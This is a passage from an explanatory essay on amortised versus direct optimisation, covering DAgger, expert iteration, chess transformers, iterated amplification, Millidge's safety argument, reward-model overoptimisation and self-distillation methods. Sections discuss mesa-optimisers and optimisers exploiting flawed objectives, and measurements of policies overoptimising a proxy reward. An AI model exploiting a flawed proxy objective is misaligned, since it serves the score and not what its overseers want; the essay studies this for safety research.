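The extra factor of T arises because an error at any step can spoil every later step. Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which each prediction uses the previous one as input. With one error per thousand predictions in training and 100 steps, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

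Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data in the learner's own states:

1. Run the expert, record what it does, and train a first policy on the record.
2. Run the policy, and have the expert label every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these labels to the dataset and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

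If ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. When one mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger achieves this guarantee, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

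Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. A policy that copied a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because the laps were all similar and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state, so the policy was amortising a search. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its games did not include positions right next to one, and a policy trained on them often got stuck there. DAgger's policies reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them.

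DAgger needs an expert that can label any state on request. Labelling is tedious for a person, but a search algorithm can do it as often as the computing budget allows. On-policy distillation applies the same approach to language models.

### Search and policy improving each other

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced *expert iteration*, which, unlike DAgger, improves the expert as well as the network that imitates it. The paper tested the method on the board game Hex. The expert is a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. The network learns to predict the moves the search chooses, and the next search uses the improved network to decide which moves to explore.

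DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, works in a similar way. For each position, its network outputs a probability p for every legal move and an estimate v of who will win. The search then looks ahead many times, favouring moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has rarely tried. The share of these visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. At the end of the game the program also knows the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the training loss is

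(z − v)² − Σ π log p

with the sum over legal moves. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Looking ahead, the search finds that the second move leads to better positions and spends 650 of its 800 visits there. Training then pulls the network's probability for that move from 30% towards 81%. The next search starts from this better guess and can spend its visits on finding something better still. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and went on to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion by 100 games to 0.

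The search remains useful after all this training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. With 400 look-aheads per move it had an Elo rating of 2,470, and with its policy network alone it had 1,777. (Elo measures playing strength, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.)

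### A chess engine's evaluations in one network

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a strong search a network could learn from enough examples. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after a given move. To play, the program has the network rate each legal move and picks the best, without looking any further ahead.

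| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% | 15 ms |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2,259 | 94.5% | 32 ms |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2,299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| AlphaZero with search | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |

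Memorisation cannot explain these results, since fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess. But in the tournament it rated 412 points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Strong players who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder in each. Doubling the model from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would close the gap.

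The network is an inefficient way to save computation. It is about 1.5 seconds faster per move than the teacher, so it would have to play roughly 520 million moves to save as much time as it took to generate the labels alone. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a network with search, took about twice as long per move as the largest transformer and was 559 points stronger. Ruoss and colleagues were not trying to build a competitive engine, and they describe their models as impractically slow for computer chess tournaments.

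The choice of label made a large difference. Of three small models trained on 40 million examples each, the two that predicted Stockfish's evaluations of moves or positions came out about 250 Elo points ahead of the one that predicted only Stockfish's best move. A label that gives only the best move contains no information about how much worse the alternatives are.

### Amplification, with a person in place of the search

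A Go program can count the points at the end of the game, but nobody has a similar rule for judging a policy proposal or a long scientific argument. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) for tasks that lack such a rule. IDA uses the same loop as AlphaGo Zero but replaces the tree search with a procedure led by a person.

The loop starts with a model that imitates a person answering fairly easy questions. In the amplification step, a person splits a harder question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the answers. This is slower than asking the model once, but the answer should be better. The distillation step trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the new model. If every question splits into ten, after three rounds the model approximates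 the result of working through a tree of a thousand small questions, which nobody has actually done.

When distillation is by imitation, the model learns to reproduce a process that a person directs, and no step rewards it for exploiting a score. For the result to be safe, the combined procedure must be at least as trustworthy as the person leading it, and every round of training must preserve this. Either condition could fail unnoticed. In AlphaGo Zero, the result of a game doesn't depend on the network's evaluations, so results eventually contradict the wrong ones. In IDA, a mistake that the person overlooks becomes training data for the next round. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei got the loop to work in 2018 on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a program standing in for the person. Those problems have known answers and decompositions,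 so the experiments provide little evidence about how errors would accumulate on open-ended questions.

### Millidge's argument

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts amortised optimisers, which have learned the answers, with direct optimisers, which search for the best answer at the moment of use.

A chess program that relies on tree search needs only the rules and computing time. Given more time, it can find moves unlike anything that it or anyone else has played. The same is true of a direct optimiser with a more consequential objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, more computation makes it easier to find answers that exploit the error, and the optimiser's past behaviour doesn't limit how strange those answers can be. The designer's only real control is the objective. Much early writing on AI risk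 was about this kind of system, and Millidge agrees that it would be dangerous.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning without planning count as amortised, because reward changes the weights during training but the finished policy does not search for reward. An amortised system's behaviour in a new situation depends on its training data and how it generalises from them. More computing power brings it closer to the distribution of those data, which may be far from the best possible answer. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contain no such book, so a perfect model of the data would return today's speculation about what such a book might say.

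If that is right, and dangerous behaviour has low probability in the training data, a better model should also be safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralisation, where the model gives dangerous behaviour more probability than the data support. Sudden jumps in ability should be less likely, because returns to data and computing power diminish smoothly. Developers could in theory predict before deployment how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and they could influence its behaviour through the training data as well as the reward. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimisation and to be mostly amortised, but is very uncertain about this.

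The chess transformers support the point about data. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions from the training set. When they kept the natural frequencies, in which common openings dominate, a small model trained with the same objective and teacher solved 49.9% of a set of puzzles instead of 83.3%.

The networks also got weaker on unfamiliar boards, as Millidge's argument predicts. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, the 9-million-parameter transformer's rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model on Stockfish's top-ranked moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of the engine. It came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960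 and last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. But 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde were legal, even though it wasn't restricted to legal moves. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's top-ranked move.

So the rules of chess carried over to new situations much better than good strategy did. This is only partly reassuring, because a weak move can still do harm, and a developer could not have predicted from the model's results on ordinary boards which of the two abilities would carry over. One commenter on Millidge's post had similar doubts about predicting behaviour before deployment, because scaling laws are derived from inputs like the training data and it isn't clear that they give precise predictions for other inputs.

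### Networks that learn to search

Another objection is that the best way to predict the result of a search may be to carry one out. A network trained to predict good answers could therefore learn a search procedure. Safety researchers call such a learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Millidge accepts that this could happen, and that developers would then overestimate the safety of their system and underestimate how far it can generalise. But Millidge considers powerful mesa-optimisers unlikely within a single pass through current networks, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and no loops or branches. Commenters replied that nobody knows what architecture an optimiser needs. One of them also warned against inferring search from goal-directed behaviour, since a large store of learned heuristics can produce the same behaviour.

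Chess gives some evidence here. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a network but kept the number of parameters fixed. Networks with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, four layers 40.5%, eight 79.5% and sixteen 81.3%, and 32 layers brought no further gain. More layers allow more steps of calculation, which would help a network search, but depth also helps with many other tasks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for search more directly by examining the activations of Leela Chess Zero's policy network. In some positions, the network represented good moves from later in the game and relied on them to choose the current move. This look-ahead was short and in a narrow domain, far from the open-ended optimiser that Millidge worries about, but it happened in a single pass, so a lack of loops does not rule out look-ahead.

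### What a flawed objective does to the training data

Millidge's case for amortised systems is strongest when the data are harmless. Data produced by optimisation have the flaws of the objective used to produce them. The chess transformers show this on a small scale. When Stockfish finds a forced win, it reports the number of moves to checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues converted these reports to a winning chance of 100%, so a win in three moves and a win in five had the same label. Their program, which also has no memory of its earlier moves, sometimes alternated between winning plans until it drew or even lost. They fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all looked like certain wins.

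For language models, the objective is often the score given by a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response they would prefer. Developers can use the reward model directly through best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Or they can amortise this search by using reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses at the first attempt. Both methods optimise the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want.

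Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the original "gold" model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. The gains in gold score followed

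best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with α and β fitted separately for each method. Here α reflects the early improvement and β the later damage. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the best stopping point at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. With more samples than that, the chosen responses would get worse by the gold standard. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so did less damage.

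So amortising the search did not remove the flaw. In one respect the result even reversed Millidge's argument, because reinforcement learning, the amortised method, could move far from past behaviour more easily than best-of-n. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples take the model 5.9 nats from its initial behaviour and a million take it only 12.8. Under reinforcement learning the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, with no comparable slowdown. Gao and colleagues caution that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning diverges much more for the same gain. At equal proxy scores the two looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

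Part of Millidge's distinction still holds. A developer can test a trained policy, stop training near the peak and release fixed weights, whereas anyone who runs best-of-n can increase n later. But to find the peak, the developer needs a better measure than the proxy. In the experiment, the gold model provided one by construction. With real users, the developer needs more human judgement, which can also be wrong about what people want.

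*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these measurements to methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, these methods also overoptimised, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the difference between the two curves may matter less than Gao's results suggested.

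Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, they prove that the gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, σ is the spread in quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the amount of preference data determines the limit, and further optimisation cannot raise it. The limit grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 40%.

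Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, but log M fit nearly as well, at 0.990. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights samples to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. They trained no policies, so the new law is still untested for amortised optimisation.

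### Models that do both

Direct and amortised optimisation are now hard to separate in practice. Millidge already regarded chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, as a basic form of direct optimisation. Current reasoning models go much further, because reinforcement learning trains them to write long chains of reasoning in which they try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. Training amortises the skill of searching, but the model still searches each time it is used. Each token it writes feeds into the next pass, so the fixed length of a single pass no longer limits the calculation. Millidge also mentions this route to a mesa-optimiser, and notes that the purpose of a scratchpad is to pass information between passes.

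A search that chooses among a trained network's suggestions keeps some of the safety that Millidge attributes to amortised systems. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the divergence grows so slowly that even a million samples cannot take the model very far from what it was already likely to write. But this limit applies only to one round of search. If developers train the next model on the search's best results, as in expert iteration, unusual answers become ordinary and the next search starts from there. A commenter on Millidge's post said that with unlimited computing power, the training data would eventually include the harmful solutions that a direct optimiser would have found, and removing them could be as hard as keeping the search away from them in the first place.

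## Language models trained to do without prompts, extra samples or reasoning

A language model often answers better if it is given detailed instructions, makes several attempts or reasons in writing first. Each of these adds computation to every query. Developers can train much of the benefit into the weights by using one model in two roles. The teacher answers using the instructions, attempts or reasoning, and the student learns to give the same answer without them.

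### Long prompts

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2021 with a long prompt that made a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They called the method context distillation. Write c for the prompt, x for an input, y for a response and y<t for the part of the response before position t. The teacher p₀ is a frozen copy of the model that receives both c and x, and the student pθ receives only x. Training minimises

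E Σₜ KL( p₀(· | c, x, y<t) ‖ pθ(· | x, y<t) )

where the average is over inputs and over responses that the teacher writes. At each position the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the single token the teacher happened to choose. The inputs need no labels, and a language model can write them.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method from one fixed prompt to instructions, worked examples and written reasoning. On ten language tasks, an 11-billion-parameter model with instructions and examples in its prompt scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Without them, it scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after. The distilled model kept about three quarters of the benefit and used an eleventh of the tokens. On a task of translating questions into database queries, accuracy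 was 28.2% with eight examples in the prompt, 27.9% after distilling them, and only 18.9% after fine-tuning directly on the same eight. Distillation probably did better than direct fine-tuning because it let the model practise on many generated questions instead of only eight.

The choice of practice inputs matters, as it does for any amortised method. Snell and colleagues trained a student on four classification tasks, with a number in the input indicating which task to do, then retrained it with the numbers reassigned. When each number appeared in training only with its own task's inputs, the student was right 68% of the time with the correct number and 61% with a wrong one. It had learned to recognise the task from the input and mostly ignored the number. Mixing the inputs during training changed these figures to 70% and 16%.

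### Extra samples

Best-of-N sampling has an exact target that a model can learn to imitate. Suppose no two responses get the same score, and let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the original model p scores no higher than y. When each single response is improbable, best-of-N returns y with probability close to

N F(y)ᴺ⁻¹ p(y | x)

For N = 16, a response better than 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely as before, and a median one becomes about 2,000 times less likely. No response can become more than 16 times as likely.

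This gives the formula for best-of-N's KL divergence from the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N. The log ratio of the two probabilities is log N + (N − 1) log F(y), and the average of log F(y) over the responses best-of-N returns is −1/N. For N = 16, the divergence is about 1.84 nats. If responses can tie, or only a few are possible, the divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound.

Best-of-N distillation trains a model so that a single sample follows this distribution. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the winning responses. BOND (Google DeepMind, 2024) estimates F(y) by comparing a response with others from the original model, and trains on both directions of the KL divergence. It can also distil best-of-2 in successive rounds. The better of two winners from groups of eight is the best of sixteen, so four rounds aim at best-of-16 without needing sixteen samples at once.

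The bound applies to the target, so a student that misses the target may end up further away than the bound allows. More rounds raise N, which raises the bound. Distillation also inherits the reward model's flaws, because F ranks responses by the same scores that Gao and colleagues found unreliable under heavy optimisation.

### Written reasoning

Snell and colleagues also distilled written reasoning. They taught a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the working, and it reached 93% accuracy. They then trained a student on only the final answers, and its accuracy without working rose from 0% to 94.7%. A model trained first on the working and then on direct answers reached only 72%. When a larger general-purpose model was trained on addition alongside other tasks, its accuracy on eight-digit sums rose only from 1% to 17%.

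In 2024 another group tried a wider range of procedures on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. They ran each procedure on unlabelled inputs, discarded the intermediate text, and kept only answers that the procedure gave consistently, as judged, for example, by majority vote. They then fine-tuned the model to give those answers directly.

One procedure has the model rephrase a question in more detail before answering. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, the model scored 30.0% directly, 44.5% with rephrasing and 98.0% after distillation. The distilled model outperformed the rephrasing procedure partly because a vote over eight attempts had removed many errors from the training answers. Without this filter, it scored 87.5%. Distilling the model's own direct answers, with the filter but without rephrasing, gave 69.5%, so a good part of the gain came from training on filtered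 answers to the task. On a coin-flip puzzle, rephrasing raised accuracy from 56.1% to 77.2%, and the distilled model kept nearly all of this gain, at 75.7%.

Another procedure rewrites the question to remove irrelevant material and hints about which answer the user favours. The distilled model did about as well as the full procedure on such biased questions, and its answers were shorter than the original model's direct answers.

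The group also distilled a procedure for judging which of two responses is better. The full procedure lists criteria, scores each response on them and averages the scores, which takes five to six times as much computation as a direct judgement. For this task, the filter kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. The distilled model needed only four tokens per verdict and agreed with human experts more often than the full procedure did in all eight categories of a standard test.

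Distillation failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The model did much better with written reasoning than without it, but training on the resulting answers gave poor accuracy no matter how the group sampled from the model.

The likely obstacle is that these answers are too hard to predict in a single pass. To get even the first digit right, the model must already have worked out several results that depend on each other, which may take more steps than a single pass allows. Rephrasing and removing bias mainly make the question clearer, and a single pass may then be enough to answer it. Addition also needs several dependent steps, but they are always the same, and a program can generate as many practice sums as training requires.

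The GSM8K experiment is a weak test of this explanation, because the student had only 7,461 training questions and 43% of its target answers were wrong. Better evidence comes from experiments that remove the reasoning a little at a time during training. Models trained this way do much better than models whose reasoning is removed all at once, but still not as well as models that write out their reasoning.

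### Teachers with extra information

More recent work on self-distillation mostly keeps the written reasoning and tries to improve it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher, often a larger model, supplies next-token probabilities at every position in it. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models whose developers used the method. In January 2026, three groups proposed using the same model as both teacher and student and giving the teacher extra text.

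*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) called its version on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposed self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO).

| Method | What only the teacher receives | Teacher's weights |
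|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A reference solution to the problem | The student's initial weights |
| SDFT | An expert's response to the same prompt | A moving average of the student's |
| SDPO | Error messages and failed tests, or a successful attempt by the student | A moving average, or a mixture with the initial weights |

All three minimise a loss of the form

E Σₜ D( p_T(· | x, c, y<t), pθ(· | x, y<t) )

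where c is now the extra text for this particular problem, D is a KL divergence or a relative of it, and the student writes y. Only the student's probabilities receive gradients. The teacher writes nothing during training, so its targets take one pass over the finished response, which is much quicker than generating another.

Training on the student's own text addresses the compounding errors that DAgger was designed to reduce. In an experiment on choosing a software tool for a request, Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with training on a fixed set of responses from the same teacher. Training on the fixed set worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's responses but worse than SDFT.

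Hübotter and colleagues found the same in competitive programming. Fine-tuning on the initial teacher's correct programs reached an accuracy of 42.7%, and SDPO reached 48.8%. SDPO's teacher normally improves along with the student, but SDPO reached the same accuracy with the teacher frozen at its initial weights, so the teacher's improvement doesn't explain the difference.

### Gains and forgetting

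Zhao and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3 family and tested them on three sets of competition mathematics problems. They compared OPSD with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses and rewards the correct ones. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, best | OPSD, after 100 steps |
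|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

The "best" columns take the highest scores from several points in training, which inflates both methods' results. At a fixed stopping point, OPSD's advantage is clear only for the smallest model. The finding that OPSD needs less computation is more robust. It used one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO used eight of up to about 16,000 tokens each. GRPO also learns nothing from a problem when all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, which happened in more than half of its batches within 100 steps.

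Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models, mainly as a baseline for their own method, which uses a steered model as the teacher. OPSD raised average accuracy in mathematics on all five, by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Three models were more accurate with OPSD than with GRPO, by at most half a point, and the other two were less accurate, one of them by 1.8 points. They trained only one model on programming problems, and it solved 49.6% at the first attempt both before and after OPSD.

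The gains from SDFT were larger, but the models knew its tasks less well. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After SDFT, the model got every detail right on 89% of direct questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% when it had the correct article in its prompt. On questions that needed the new facts but didn't ask for them directly, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after fine-tuning. They also trained a reasoning model on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by nearly a third, while SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses only a little.

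SDFT also reduced forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on three skills in turn, it lost much of each skill under ordinary fine-tuning once training on the next began, but largely kept them under SDFT. One reason may be that the teacher's targets are close to what the model already does. On the tool-use task, a teacher with an expert's response in its prompt got every answer right and diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the experts' responses. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical account using a simplified model of reasoning as paths through a graph. In that model, self-distillation changes only a few steps, whereas fine-tuning gradually removes old correct paths that conflict with the new task.

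Some forgetting remains. Hübotter and colleagues measured it after training on programming problems:

| Training | Programming accuracy | Average of four scores on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct programs | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

SDPO lost about half as much on the other tasks as fine-tuning on the teacher's programs, and only slightly less than GRPO.

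These methods rely on the model's ability to use the extra text. SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, but was four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion. SDFT also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, because the student generates responses during training. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although its prompt contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss mostly fixed this.

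### What the student can learn from information it lacks

A fixed prompt gives the teacher the same information for every input, so a student with enough capacity could learn all of it. A reference solution applies to only one problem, and the student will not have one for a new problem. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 90% with one reference solution and 10% with another, and nothing in the student's input indicates which solution applies. If training minimises the KL divergence from teacher to student, the student's best prediction is the average, 50%. *dOPSD* (2026) cites a more general analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which concludes that when the extra information is specific to each problem, the student can recover only a weak consensus of the teachers that had it.

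That consensus may still be useful, since correct solutions to many problems share methods and habits. But it makes it unclear how much the reference solutions contribute. In OPSD, the teacher runs in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which produces long reflective reasoning, while the student has this mode turned off, so some of the gain could come from moving the student towards the model's existing thinking style. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared correct references with other conditions and found that their benefit depended on the teacher's mode, the size of the model and the dataset. Better test scores alone therefore do not prove that the student learned from the solutions.

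The targets also carry less information later in a response, because a long passage already written by the student largely determines what comes next, and the extra text given to the teacher changes the teacher's predictions less. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on 4,096 tokens of each response instead of 1,024. They also had to cap each token's contribution to the loss, because stylistic words such as reasoning connectives could dominate it at the expense of the mathematics.

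SDPO can also serve as a per-input procedure. Hübotter and colleagues applied it to one hard programming problem at a time, using the error messages from each failed attempt to update the weights. SDPO was as likely to find a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts. Reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward cannot do this, because it has nothing to learn from until the first success.

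### Documents turned into weight updates

Context distillation needs a new training run for every prompt. This is practical for a system prompt that millions of users share, but not for a document that one person wants to ask about. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network, can amortise these training runs by learning to predict the weight update for each document.

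Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork H, with weights φ, that turns a document c into a LoRA update for a frozen model p with weights θ. It minimises the context distillation loss averaged over many documents:

E KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

where x is a question about the document and y is the model's response to it with the document in its prompt. The frozen model first processes the document. The hypernetwork then takes the activations from each layer and outputs the two small matrices of that layer's LoRA update. For a long document, it handles chunks of up to 8,000 tokens separately and joins the resulting matrices, so longer documents get updates of higher rank.

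The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and three sets of questions about long documents. In the table, a score of 1 means the score the model gets with the document, truncated where necessary, in its prompt.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.2 |
| Distillation with 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 0.419 | 0.446 | 73–87 |
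| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 0.528 | 0.480 | 410–465 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.901 | 1.041 | 0.945 | 40–42 |

The last row is an upper limit, since a real system would not know the question in advance. Among the usable methods, the hypernetwork was the most accurate on two of the three sets and far faster on all of them. On a set of short passages it scored 0.866, while distillation with 100 generated questions scored 0.650 and took over ten minutes per passage. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that training on millions of documents taught the hypernetwork to do what distillation would do with many more questions. They expect distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions per document to overtake it.

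Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight H200 processors, or 3.5 million processor-seconds. It takes less total processor time than distillation on 25 questions only after roughly 7,400 to 8,400 documents, not counting the time to generate its training data. Each language model needs its own hypernetwork. Leaving the document in the prompt needs no training and is usually more accurate, so the hypernetwork is most useful when people ask many questions about the same long document or when memory is limited. To answer from a document of 128,000 tokens, the model needed over 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the document in the prompt, and less than 50 megabytes with the LoRA update.

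The hypernetwork worked well on documents longer than those in its training data. In a simplified test, Charakorn and colleagues trained it to store a four-digit number hidden in passages of at most 256 tokens, and it remained nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens. However, its updates made the model worse at answering questions unrelated to the document. After the hypernetwork converted the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into an update, the model scored 0.096 on unrelated questions, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in the prompt. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. Charakorn and colleagues think the drop occurred because every question in the hypernetwork's training was about the document, and they suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

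They also propose a semi-amortised version, which would start further distillation from the predicted update. Other groups have given the hypernetwork different inputs. *vSFT* (2026) describes extensions to code repositories and to skills for AI agents, and itself uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights from a supervisor's written feedback. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the updates for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer independently. The hypernetwork in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) predicts a separate update for every query. It needs no correct answer or objective when it is in use, which saves the computation of optimising but leaves the system without a loss for checking the update.

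## First attempts to train activation steering into weights

Context distillation moves the effect of a prompt into a model's weights. From 2023, researchers tried to do the same with activation steering, partly because steering needs special software. A company that hosts models may let customers upload a LoRA but not edit activations, while a model with the effect in its weights runs wherever the original does. The other reason was that steering at run time often changes more than its users intend.

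### Side effects at run time

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 barely changed the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Even within it, some features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by 3.9%. Some of these results may come from the implementation, which also altered how the model processed the user's question.

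Later studies found similar problems. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with features substantially lowers performance even when it controls the target behaviour. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), steering against stereotypes in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained a model on 1,000 recent facts. It then answered 93% of questions about them correctly, but it also made up more answers to other questions. With steering, it made up answers only as often as it had originally, but its accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%.

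Training the effect of steering into the weights does not by itself remove the side effects, because a model that copied its steered activations exactly would copy those too. Training also has to protect the rest of the model's behaviour, and the early methods do this in quite different ways.

### LoRRA: regression onto shifted activations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, began with a form of steering that computes a new vector for every input. The model processes the input twice, once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". The method then adds a quarter of the difference between the two sets of activations, called the contrast vector, to the activations of an ordinary run. A change at one layer affects all the later ones, so the method has to recompute the vector at each layer in turn. This takes more than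 three times the computation of an unsteered run.

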